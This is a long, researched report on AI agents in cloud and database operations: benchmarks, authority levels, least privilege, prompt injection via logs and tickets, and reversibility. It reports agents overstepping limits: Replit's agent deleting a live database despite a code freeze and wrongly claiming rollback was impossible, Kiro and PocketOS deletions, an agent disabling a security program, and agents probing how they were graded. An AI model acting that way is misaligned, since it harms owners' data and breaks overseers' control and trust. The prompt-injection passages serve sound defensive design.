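*Coding agents are guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines instructions for development and operations work that leave out important details. For example, "free up space on the database server" doesn't specify whether old backups may be deleted. An engineer would probably ask, whereas an agent that guesses might delete them. Fu and colleagues report that coding agents overstepped an action boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. These percentages don't show how serious the violations were, and deleting a backup is much worse than restarting a test server. But they suggest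 that a company should state what an agent must leave alone, as well as what it should achieve.

In DBA-Bench (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), human database administrators did far better than the best automated baseline. According to Fu and colleagues, the benchmark has 106 tasks on live PostgreSQL databases, ten of them with misleading alerts, and it checks for unwanted side effects. It doesn't check whether a repair lasts, so the gap between humans and automated systems in safe repairs could differ from the measured one. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, draws its faults from database manuals and companies' records of real incidents, and reports "persistent performance limitations" in several database agents.

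An agent can cause damage before it starts the repair. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent must recover data from a damaged SQLite database. Some of the data exists only in a separate log of recent changes. If the agent opens the database before copying that log, SQLite may process the log automatically and discard the pages needed for the recovery. Of the 18 agent configurations, 13 made this kind of mistake at least once. Allowing an agent only to inspect a system is therefore not always harmless, because some diagnostic tools change what they inspect.

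### Repairs that last and repairs that are finished

Gao and colleagues gave agents twelve tasks on containers, virtual machines and physical servers, with full administrator rights and usually 30 minutes per attempt. They tested 18 configurations, which combined five agent programs with models from nine companies, and ran each configuration three times per task. The best configuration, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

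The researchers divided their checks into three groups:

| What they checked | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The service works | 91.5% |
| The repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 80.9% |
| The agent has removed leftovers from the incident | 38.9% |

The three groups come from different mixes of tasks, so they don't show how many repairs passed the first check and failed the next. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, a rebuilt server had a new digital identity that didn't match the central registry, so clients couldn't fetch data. Most agents that restored the service left a marker showing that the incident was still open, and only 1 of 54 cleanup checks passed. Whether that matters depends on the company. An open marker may only annoy the next engineer, but a leftover setting or temporary server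 can cause another fault or add to the bill.

Gao and colleagues also looked for dangerous commands, using a language model and their own review, and flagged 27 of the 16,511 recorded (0.16%). Twenty-two were attempts to find out how the grading worked. The other five included deleting live copies of data on a database cluster and switching off a security program on seven servers because one of its rules was in the way. The low rate offers little reassurance, because the logs were incomplete and a single command of this kind can do more damage than the original fault.

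### Several faults at once

An agent in these tests usually gets one incident with a clear beginning and end. SREGym (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a set of 90 Kubernetes tasks, is more realistic. According to Fu and colleagues, it adds background noise and failures that can continue after their trigger has gone, like the repeated requests in the payment incident. A repair counts if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

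*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites top SREGym scores of 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair. If both figures cover the same tasks, the agent with the top repair score must have fixed some faults without an accepted diagnosis. Fu and colleagues found no check in SREGym on the scope of a repair or whether it lasts, so the 78.5% mainly measures recovery.

Tian and colleagues built a much harsher test. They start about sixty faults in an hour on one of three demonstration applications, so about six are active at any moment. They remove each fault after four to twelve minutes. Every two minutes, the agent receives all the alerts so far and has 110 seconds to investigate and act. For each fault, it earns a third of a point for linking the right alerts to an incident, another third for finding the cause, and the last third for repairing the fault in time. It must earn each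 third to be eligible for the next.

The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It used fixed rules to group the alerts and called the model Kimi K2.5 once in each two-minute round. A program with fixed rules and no language model came second with 33.5, ahead of Claude Code and Codex. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Only the top-scoring method took any faults through all three stages, with one of 57 in one run and two of 59 in another.

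One of the recorded runs shows how little time the agents had. Claude Code identified the service that a faulty release had broken, then tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the safety rules rejected. At minute 52 it made the right repair and rolled the service back to its previous version, but the testers removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect.

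Tian and colleagues also measured how many user requests failed or were slow, compared with a run in which no agent acted. One method that used Kimi K2.5 increased this number by about 50%. The largest reduction was 23%, but the method that achieved it repaired no faults, so the differences may partly reflect chance or temporary relief.

The test used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with a budget of less than $8 per run, and stronger models might do better. It also included sixty faults in an hour, which few companies experience. When one of the agents faced only five faults in a run, it handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test. Other conditions also differed, so the smaller number of faults may not explain the improvement.

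### Why scores from different benchmarks can't be compared

The headline figures for repairing Kubernetes applications and repairing databases measure different things, so they don't show that agents are better at one than the other.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Check that the repair lasts | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-Arena | Passing both gates | Yes | 64.3% of trials |
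| InfraBench | Passing every check on a task | On some tasks | 77.8% of attempts |
| SREGym | Fault gone and system healthy | None reported | 78.5% of repairs |
| DBA-Bench | Safe repair of a database | None reported | 17.9% of scenarios |
| Qi and colleagues' test | A repair plan on the list of valid plans | No | 60.3% of incidents |
| SRE-Marathon | Partial credit for alerts, cause and repair | The service must stay healthy | 41.3 of 100 points |

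An agent can score well in SRE-Marathon without repairing anything. One method earned 25.6 points just by grouping alerts correctly. In Incident-Arena, by contrast, an agent that understood every incident but repaired none would score zero.

Running in Claude Code on both benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 completed 72% of attempts perfectly on InfraBench but passed only 36% of trials on Incident-Arena. The benchmarks used different faults, permissions, time limits and checks, and the Incident-Arena figure averages five effort settings. The gap therefore doesn't show that Incident-Arena's faults are twice as hard to repair.

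The same set of runs can be scored in several ways. On InfraBench, Claude Fable 5 averages 89.2%, gets a perfect score in 77.8% of attempts, and gets at least one perfect score in three attempts on 83.3% of tasks. The average also depends on the weights, because Gao and colleagues give more weight to checks that few agents pass. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest one may score about 53%, rather than the 87.5% it would get if all checks counted equally.

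Gao and colleagues warn that a lower score on one set of tasks doesn't show that those tasks are harder, and that such a claim would require a matched comparison. The same agents would have to attempt both sets with the same time, permissions and definition of success. Likewise, the 93.4% success rate of human administrators in DBA-Bench is a useful standard for agents that attempt the same database repairs, but it can't serve as the human score for Incident-Arena, for which Fu and colleagues report no results for engineers.

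## Authority: what the agent may do and whose text it follows

In 448 of the failed Incident-Arena trials, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit. The test system accepted these changes, and only the grading marked them as wrong. A company can configure its own systems to reject forbidden changes.

An agent's *authority* is what it may do, from giving advice to changing production systems. Its *capability* is what it can do well, and its *instructions* are what someone has told it to do. Suppose the web shop's cost agent is good at spotting idle servers and its prompt includes "never touch production", but it works through an account that can delete any server. Its authority still includes deleting production servers. A better model would increase its capability and a stricter prompt would change its instructions, but only a change to the account would reduce its authority.

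Zhao and colleagues formalize this. At each step, an agent may run a query or a test, act, escalate or stop. It may take only actions from the set it is allowed to carry out at that moment without a new human decision. More evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but it doesn't expand that set.

### Five levels of authority

The same survey sorts systems into five levels by the strongest thing each one does without a new human decision.

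| Level | What the system does | Example from cost management |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Offline analytic | Scores or ranks data that someone supplies | Ranks servers by unused capacity |
| 1: Copilot | Retrieves, explains and recommends | Explains a higher bill and suggests a smaller server |
| 2: Read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries | Looks up the server's load, owner and recent changes |
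| 3: Supervised operator | Carries out a specific change after a person approves it | Resizes the server once an engineer agrees |
| 4: Bounded closed loop | Carries out reversible actions that people approved in advance | Switches off test servers at night |

Each higher level needs stronger safeguards. Zhao and colleagues ask for an audit log and a rule for when to stop at level 2, and for a preview, approval and rollback at level 3. Level 4 also needs limits on the permitted actions, a canary, a check of the result and a kill switch.

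IBM's FinOps agent chooses its own queries and files tickets, which puts it at level 2. But if the company's ticketing software carries out resize tickets automatically, the agent in effect works at level 4, possibly with none of the safeguards for that level.

Zhao and colleagues searched for published systems up to August 2026 and classified 22 that use language models. They judged each system by what it did in its evaluation and ignored what its designers planned for later. Fourteen were copilots, six were read-only investigators, none was a supervised operator, and two worked as bounded closed loops. Using several agents didn't raise a system's level. For example, mABC has a panel of specialised agents vote on a diagnosis, but it counts as a copilot because it works only from evidence that someone supplies.

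The two systems with write access are Nissist and STRATUS. Nissist carries out the troubleshooting-guide steps its software supports and passes the rest to an engineer. The evidence for it is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. That study didn't analyse rollback, so Nissist's place at level 4 describes its actions, not their safety. STRATUS separates its read-only agents from a repair agent that can undo its changes. Its guarantee against making things worse assumes, among other things, that nobody else changes the system at the same time and that undoing a change restores the earlier state. Its developers tested it on benchmarks.

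Neither system has a controlled measurement of outcomes in production. The only such evidence Zhao and colleagues found is for Narya, an older system that doesn't use a language-model agent. Narya predicts failures and chooses preventive actions from a narrow list, and its results cover fifteen months.

The audit excludes claims that appear only in marketing, so it can't show how many companies let agents change production systems. AWS, for example, promotes automated incident remediation as "the next frontier" for operations teams. The absence of supervised operators may also be weak evidence about practice, because a prototype on a test system often has nobody on duty to approve its changes.

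### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to view and analyse their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays that account in most detail. Engineers had allowed Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, to make changes without intervening. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

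Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. Afterwards it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

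The two accounts still disagree, or leave gaps, on several points:

- **The deletion.** Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.
- **The length.** An Amazon spokesperson called the disruption brief, as Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters, but the company's statements give no duration to set against the 13 hours.
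- **A second outage.** Employees said that Amazon's Q Developer assistant had been involved in an earlier one, according to Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. Amazon first said that this incident had not affected customer-facing services, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident concerned an internal system.
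- **The permissions.** It is unclear whether one role was set up wrongly or whether AWS routinely gave its agents everything their operators had.

The public evidence consists of claims by anonymous employees and opposing statements from Amazon. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) sets out both accounts and names AI as the main cause, but software made that classification, so it doesn't settle which account is right. The commentator at Last Week in AWS found Amazon's reaction more telling than the outage, because the company usually publishes a terse notice about a disruption rather than demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage. Amazon clearly cares how people see its AI tools, which doesn't make its account false but is a reason to want the internal postmortem that the Financial Times says exists.

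### "User error, not AI"

Spelled out, Amazon's argument runs roughly like this:

1. The engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have had.
2. With the right permissions, the interruption would not have happened.
3. Any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same interruption with that role.
4. So the cause was user error and not AI.

Both sides accept that the permissions were broad. But if the Financial Times is right that AWS treated agents as extensions of their operators, the broad permissions were a matter of policy, and "user error" is a poor description of them.

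Narrower permissions would also plausibly have prevented the interruption, because an account without the right to delete an environment can't delete one. This makes the over-broad role a good candidate for the root cause, which supports Amazon's position. But if the Financial Times' report is right, the interruption also required the agent's choice to delete a working environment, so the role being a cause doesn't rule out that choice as another.

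Even if any tool could have done the same, a company needs to know how likely each tool is to do it. An engineer with that role could also delete a production environment to fix a fault, but most would probably hesitate. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can check.

The conclusion therefore goes further than the premises, which support the claim that the permissions were wrong but do not establish whether an agent makes wrong permissions more dangerous.

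Which account is right matters less for design than the dispute in the press suggests. If Amazon is right, a company should check its roles for excess permissions, whether a person or an agent uses them. If the Financial Times' sources are right, even a correctly configured engineer's role is too broad for an agent, which needs a narrower role of its own. If Kiro made the change, that narrower role would have prevented the interruption on either account. Companies also tighten their rules after purely human mistakes, so The Decoder's argument that Amazon's new safeguards are hard to reconcile with its claim of user error is not strong.

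Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't prevent harm if a person with broad permissions follows its bad advice. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed reports that internal Amazon documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. Amazon answered that only one of these outages on its shopping site involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool needed only a copilot's authority to contribute to the outage, because the engineer had the permissions to act on its advice.

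### A code freeze in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out changes to production systems. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible".

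The agent could do this because it had write access to the production database. A language model reads an instruction such as "change nothing" along with all its other text, and the instruction only makes some actions less likely. With a permission, the database checks which account sent a command and rejects the command if that account lacks the right, whatever the model has read or concluded.

If an agent respects the freeze in 99.9% of the steps where it might break it, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 such steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, assuming the steps are independent. Giving the agent an account without write access reduces that chance to zero for that database, unless someone has misconfigured the account.

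Afterwards, the agent generated an apology and said it had panicked, but this text is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, yet he recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature, so Lemkin could have checked.

Masad promised to separate development from production databases automatically and to add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent can't modify the production database and reads a copy of it instead. The agent can still cause data loss indirectly, because if it deletes a column in the development database, publishing the app deletes that column from production too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so preventing the loss depends on the user noticing the problem before approving.

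### Limits outside the model

Several controls work regardless of what the model outputs. IBM's FinOps agent is a useful case for examining them because it only reads data and files tickets.

Each agent should have its own account. If all three of IBM's agents logged in as the FinOps manager, they would have all her permissions, and the change log would record everything they did under her name. Separate accounts can limit each agent to the access it needs. The planning agent needs no access to Turbonomic or Apptio, the retrieval agent needs only read access, and whichever agent files tickets needs access only to ServiceNow.

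*Least privilege* means that an account has only the permissions its task requires. The ticketing account could create records in one queue, but not close them, approve them or send them to software that resizes servers. An example from AWS shows how much an agent can do within such limits. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by a member of the Kiro team, describes an agent that investigates production alarms with read-only access to AWS accounts. The system refuses it administrator roles. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and in one case it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after a night-time alarm. This is the team's own report, but it concerns the same product line as the Cost Explorer incident, and this agent had much less authority.

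Least privilege takes work to maintain. A new task fails until someone adds the missing permission, so busy teams are tempted to grant too much in advance. Read access also carries risks. A cloud bill can reveal negotiated prices and which products are growing. Some diagnostic commands alter the system they inspect, as happened with the damaged database in InfraBench.

A *short-lived credential* is a key that soon expires. Somarouthu's team issues credentials for each session and limits them to the task. On Monday morning, for example, the FinOps agent could receive a key that lets it read billing data for one hour. If the key turned up in a ticket on Tuesday, nobody could use it. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse while a key is valid, though, and a key with broader permissions could be used to delete a database in seconds. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping credentials out of the model's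 context. Other software then attaches the key to a request, so the model can't reveal it.

*Spending limits* have to cover the cost of running the agent. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an AI job at Amazon that cost $1.8 million, overshot its budget by 860% and failed. The budget was about $190,000, or $210,000 if the total cost was 860% of the budget. The spending went unnoticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). If spending was even over that time, a hard limit at the budget would have stopped the job after a little over two weeks, without relying on someone to read an alert.

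If an agent can commit to spending in exchange for discounts, the limit also has to count the full cost of each commitment. The commitment from the earlier example costs $56 an hour, or $1,344 a day, so a daily limit of $2,000 would allow it even though it costs $490,560 over a one-year term. The software should also add purchases together, because an agent could stay below a per-purchase limit by making many small ones.

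A *policy check* compares a proposed action with written rules before the action is carried out. In Zhao and colleagues' design, the agent can reach the cloud provider only through a program called a broker. The agent sends the broker a structured request, for example to change server 14 from eight processors to four. The broker checks that this agent may request this kind of change for this server, that the values make sense and that the agent is within its budget. If the request passes, the broker attaches the credential, makes the call and records it. Engineers can review and test the rules like any other code. A rule that rejects every write between two dates would have enforced Lemkin's freeze.

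Policy checks depend on accurate data. A rule that protects servers tagged "production" doesn't protect a production server whose tag is missing. Allowing changes only to servers tagged "test" is safer. An agent that can edit tags can widen its own authority, so its permission to edit them needs a limit too. Policy checks also can't determine whether a permitted change is wise. Halving the size of a test server may satisfy every rule and still ruin a load test planned for Friday.

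A list of permitted actions may not include the repair needed in an unusual outage. Zhao and colleagues accept this drawback and expect agents to gain authority through many narrow sets of reversible actions, each with its own conditions, instead of open access to a command line. The drawback matters less for cost work, since a resize can usually wait until someone extends the list.

### Logs and tickets as untrusted input

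What an agent tries to do within its permissions depends on the text it reads, and outsiders write some of that text. A web shop's logs may record what visitors type into the search box, and an incident record may include parts of customers' support tickets. A conventional monitoring program only counts or stores this text, but a language model reads it alongside its instructions and has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart.

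Text that exploits this is called a *prompt injection*, and it has worked outside the laboratory. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker inserted code into Amazon's Q Developer telling the tool to delete data from customers' computers. According to TechTarget, AWS traced the problem to an access token with too broad a scope, so a permission error again made the attack possible. That attack went through the tool's own code, but Zhao and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that text in telemetry can also influence which tools an agent calls. A 2026 talk at USENIX's SREcon conference raised the same risk for agents that read logs during an incident.

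The simplest defence is to mark logs and tickets as data and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. This probably helps, but the model may not follow that instruction, just as it may not follow a code freeze that is only stated in words.

Ordinary software can remove most free text before it reaches the model. The cost agent needs only a server's load, size and price to judge whether the server is too large, so a program can pass on those numbers and drop the rest. This works less well for fault diagnosis, because the filter may remove useful evidence, such as an error message that shows which port is wrong.

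A company can also split the work so that the agent that reads tickets has no permission to change anything. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields, such as a server number and a proposed size, and a separate program checks the form. A manipulated agent can still enter the wrong server, but it can't pass on an arbitrary command. Filters on the agent's output can catch passwords and customer data, and the company can restrict the agent's account to sending messages on internal channels.

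A false statement is harder to stop because it contains no instruction. If a ticket reads "Server 14 is no longer in use", a filter that looks for commands won't flag it, and a recommendation to delete the server may satisfy every rule. The agent should confirm the claim in a source that the ticket's writer can't edit, such as the provider's traffic figures. For the same reason, a comment that finance has approved a purchase doesn't count as approval. The broker should look for a record that only the finance team can create.

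Zhao and colleagues recommend several of these measures but give no figures for how often they fail. Until someone measures this, it is prudent to assume some manipulated text will get through and to set the agent's permissions accordingly. The likely damage from IBM's agent would be a misleading ticket or a leak of billing data, but an agent that can buy commitments could leave its owner with a year of unwanted payments.

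The risk lasts longer if an agent stores what it reads. Somarouthu's agent saves each correction as a lesson and adds it to every later session. At one point, the software that collected these lessons also stored raw ticket comments, so one wrong or malicious comment could have influenced investigations long after the ticket closed. The outdated wiki at Amazon had a similar effect, though no attacker was involved. Stored guidance therefore needs a named owner, a source, an expiry date and a review before the agent uses it.

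This also applies to the instruction files that customers upload to AWS's FinOps Agent. Anyone who can edit such a file can hide an expensive server from the agent's reports, even if they have no permissions on the server itself.

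## Reversibility: what can be undone and what a mistake costs

An agent with narrow permissions can still make mistakes, and the harm they do depends largely on whether anyone can undo them. A single command can shrink the wrong server, which may slow the web shop for half an hour, or delete the wrong disk, which may erase three months of orders.

How reversible an action is depends on three questions:

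- Can someone restore the earlier state?
- How soon?
- What harm remains afterwards?

Reversing an agent's action may not reverse its effects. If a cost agent lowers the maximum number of copies of the checkout program, an engineer can raise it again in a minute, but customers who gave up in the meantime have already bought elsewhere. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, separates reversible and irreversible effects from *compensatable* ones, which a second action can make up for. For example, a refund compensates for a double charge, but the customer still sees the extra charge and the refund on the bank statement.

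*Blast radius* means everything that a single wrong action can damage. An action can have a large blast radius and still be reversible. For example, restarting every server at once affects the whole system but usually disrupts service for only minutes, while the damage from deleting the only copy of one customer's contract is small in extent but permanent.

| Action | Can the earlier state come back? | How soon? | Harm that may remain |
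|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking a server | Yes, if the larger size is available | Minutes, with another restart | Slow pages and failed orders until someone notices |
| Changing a scaling limit | Yes | Minutes | Lost orders if the limit was too low, extra charges if it was too high |
| Deleting a disk that has a separate backup | Yes, as of the last backup | Minutes to days | The outage, and all data written since the backup |
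| Deleting a disk that has no backup | Only if the provider delays deletion | Within the delay | Permanent loss of the data |
| Buying a one-year or three-year commitment | Only within the provider's return terms | Days | Payments until the term ends |

Giving up a cloud server is one of the easier actions to undo, but a company that gives up a large one may have to wait for another. Microsoft states that customers who reserve servers on Azure, its cloud, get priority but no guarantee of capacity.

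An undo option is also useful only if someone notices the mistake before the option expires. Suppose a provider keeps deleted disks for 48 hours, and on the 5th an agent deletes a disk that the web shop reads only for its month-end accounts. The provider permanently erases the data on the 7th, but nobody notices until the 30th.

### Returning a commitment

Cloud spending commitments have strict return deadlines. AWS accepts the return of a Savings Plan within seven days of purchase if the calendar month hasn't ended and the plan costs $100 an hour or less. It refunds any upfront payment in full and charges on-demand prices for the usage the plan covered. When AWS introduced returns in March 2024, it allowed at most ten per calendar year for each management account, according to the FinOps Foundation. Outside these terms, customers can't cancel or modify a plan, according to AWS's support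 pages.

The $56-an-hour commitment from the earlier example qualifies. The company has a week to undo the purchase if an agent makes it on the 3rd, but only about twelve hours if the agent makes it at noon on the last day of the month. After that, the company owes $490,560 over one year or, at the same hourly price, $1,471,680 over three.

A company could therefore allow its agent to buy commitments only in the first three weeks of a month, and only in plans of up to $100 an hour each. Under the published terms, the company couldn't return a single $300-an-hour plan, but it could return three $100-an-hour plans, using up three of its ten returns. The one-week return window is long enough to catch a duplicate purchase or a misplaced decimal point, but usually too short for the company to find out that it will need fewer servers in four months.

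Azure reservations, Microsoft's version of a commitment, have no seven-day limit on cancellation, but a customer can cancel only $50,000 worth in any 12 months. Microsoft currently charges no cancellation fee. It says on one page that it might charge one later, without giving a date, and on another that it will charge 12%, which would be $6,000 on a $50,000 cancellation. The cap matters more for large buyers, because a commitment of $490,560 is almost ten times the cap.

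Azure customers can also exchange a reservation, with Microsoft crediting the unused part towards a new one. Miller (2026) reports in *Most Azure Reservation Exchanges End in 2027* that customers won't be able to exchange most of the important reservations they buy after February 2027. nOps, which sells cloud cost software, adds that customers can exchange an older reservation once more after that date and can still trade reservations in for a savings plan. An agent whose instructions describe Azure reservations as exchangeable will be wrong about most new purchases within months.

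### The PocketOS deletion

During an outage, it can be hard to tell whether a deletion is permanent, as an incident at PocketOS in April 2026 shows. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database at the cloud provider Railway.

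Most of what the public knows comes from a long account that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted while the outage was still going on. Copies circulate under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab wrote Railway's published version, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | The agent met a credential problem in a test environment and decided to "fix" it by deleting a storage volume | Nobody told the agent to delete a database; it was trying to fix something unrelated |
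| The access token | He had created it to manage web domains, and Railway offered no way to narrow it | It covered the whole account; narrower kinds existed, but the set-up page didn't make the choice obvious |
| The safeguards | One call deleted the volume in nine seconds, without any confirmation | The programming interface deleted at once; the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo |
| The backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went too | The deletion made them look unavailable; Railway also keeps off-site copies |
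| The data | The latest copy he could restore was three months old | Railway recovered all of it |

Railway confirms the deletion, the token's broad permissions and the lack of a delay, all of which it could check in its own systems. Crane is the main source for the agent's reasons, the nine-second figure and the harm to the rental firms. He also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. Like the apology from Replit's agent, the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

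By Crane's account, customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. He restored the three-month-old copy and helped the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Crane confirmed on Monday that the data had been recovered, according to Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*. Some records of the incident leave out the recovery, including the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which lists "significant data loss".

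The data was restored after about three days, and the remaining harm was the lost weekend and the work of reconciling the records. Much of that harm came from uncertainty. If PocketOS had known on Friday that an off-site copy existed, it could have waited for the copy or planned around it. A company can check this in advance by asking its provider to restore a test database and timing the restore.

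The incident also shows that reversibility depends on which interface an agent uses. Someone who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had two days to undo the deletion. An engineer who had tested deletion there might reasonably have told an agent that the action was safe. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

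### How STRATUS undoes its own changes

Railway's delay protects data whatever the agent does. An agent system can also include its own way of undoing changes. The most developed example comes from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. STRATUS handles each repair in five steps, without human approval:

1. A detection agent notices the failure, and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause. Both can only read.
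2. A repair agent, the only one that proposes new changes, plans a repair. Before it starts, STRATUS records the state of the system.
3. The repair agent carries out up to 20 commands. Before each change, STRATUS saves the affected setting on a stack.
4. STRATUS compares the system's severity score before and after. It keeps the changes if the score is the same or lower.
5. If the score is higher or the system has crashed, an undo agent restores the saved settings in reverse order, and the repair agent can try another plan.

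The severity score is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and lost capacity, and a complete crash gets an infinite score. In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs a faulty program version, the score rises from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. In another, moving work off a bad machine raises the score from 12 to 18, but the score then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change.

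Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *transactional no-regression*: after every completed or undone repair, the system is no worse than when the failure was detected. In their proof, reading changes nothing, a repair that STRATUS keeps doesn't raise the score, and an undone repair returns the system to its earlier state. No sequence of these steps can therefore raise the score above its starting value.

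The guarantee covers the state between repairs, which is all the other agents see. Customers also use the system during a repair. In the faulty-version example, they experience the severity of 30, and the later undo doesn't bring back their failed orders.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench. The best competing agents with the same model solved 46.2% and 9.2%. The team also ran STRATUS without some of its parts:

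| Version | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| A single attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

STRATUS solved nine problems on AIOpsLab with undo and three without it, probably because a second attempt is harder when the first has left the system in a worse state. On ITBench, undo made no difference. STRATUS solved nine problems there, and in eight of them restarting programs was enough because the injected fault didn't survive a restart. Chen and colleagues admit that restarting may not work on real faults. The evidence that undo helps repairs succeed therefore comes from the 13 AIOpsLab problems and one model.

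These results also don't measure the guarantee. They show how often STRATUS solved a problem, how long it took and what it cost, but not how often any of the agents left a system worse than before. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that grades evidence, places the evidence for STRATUS two levels below that for three operations agents with production records, although each of those records came from the operator that built the agent.

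### Where the guarantee fails

The proof depends on three assumptions, and ordinary cloud operations can break each of them.

STRATUS assumes that only one of its agents makes changes at a time, and it enforces this with a lock. The lock doesn't stop engineers, autoscalers or other companies' agents from making changes. Suppose STRATUS saves a server's settings at 2:10, an engineer raises the server's memory limit at 2:12, and STRATUS undoes its own repair at 2:15. Restoring the saved settings could also undo the engineer's change. The comparison of scores can also be misleading, because a harmful change may appear to have helped if traffic drops in the evening.

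Conflicts between agents can end just as badly. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent trying to delete a server while another tries to delete and recreate it. If both keep retrying, the outcome depends on which acts last. The paper's prototype, CloudWeaver, checks each request against a shared record of changes before passing it to the provider. In a test with six Azure operations, sending requests as soon as they were ready took 18 seconds, but one failed. Running them one by one took 33 seconds, and CloudWeaver completed all six in 26. The test was small, and CloudWeaver can only coordinate requests that pass through it.

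The proof also holds only if undo restores the earlier state exactly. To get close to this, STRATUS blocks some destructive commands and replaces others. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead. This works for settings that the cloud platform records, but Chen and colleagues concede that it is difficult for data inside applications and for effects on the outside world. Restoring saved settings cannot recall an email or cancel a three-year commitment, for instance.

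An agent may not know whether its action took effect, and so whether there is anything to undo. Suppose it buys the $56-an-hour commitment, but the connection drops before AWS's confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the company may pay $112 an hour. Sah and colleagues simulated lost confirmations with two small Llama models on 12 business tasks. Agents that simply retried duplicated an outside effect, such as a charge, in 53% of trials. In five tasks where the receiving system had no protection against repeats, duplicates appeared every time. When agents attached a unique label to each request and the receiving system checked it, every subscription renewal succeeded, compared with 40% for plain retries. Larger commercial models also did worse after faults than in normal operation, so a better model alone may not solve this.

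The last assumption is that each repair has a limited number of commands. Chen and colleagues set the limit at 20 because success rates levelled off after about 15 steps. Such a limit is easy to enforce but does little to prevent harm, since the PocketOS agent did its damage with one command. For risky actions, it would be more useful to limit the number of servers, the amount of data or the dollars affected.

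Even if all three assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the harm that the severity score detects. A change that leaves a server too small for Friday evening's load sets off no alert on a Tuesday, so STRATUS would keep it. Deleting an old backup also leaves the score unchanged. For cost work, a company would need a longer test period and a score that includes spending and the loss of backups.

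### How many bad changes a saving can pay for

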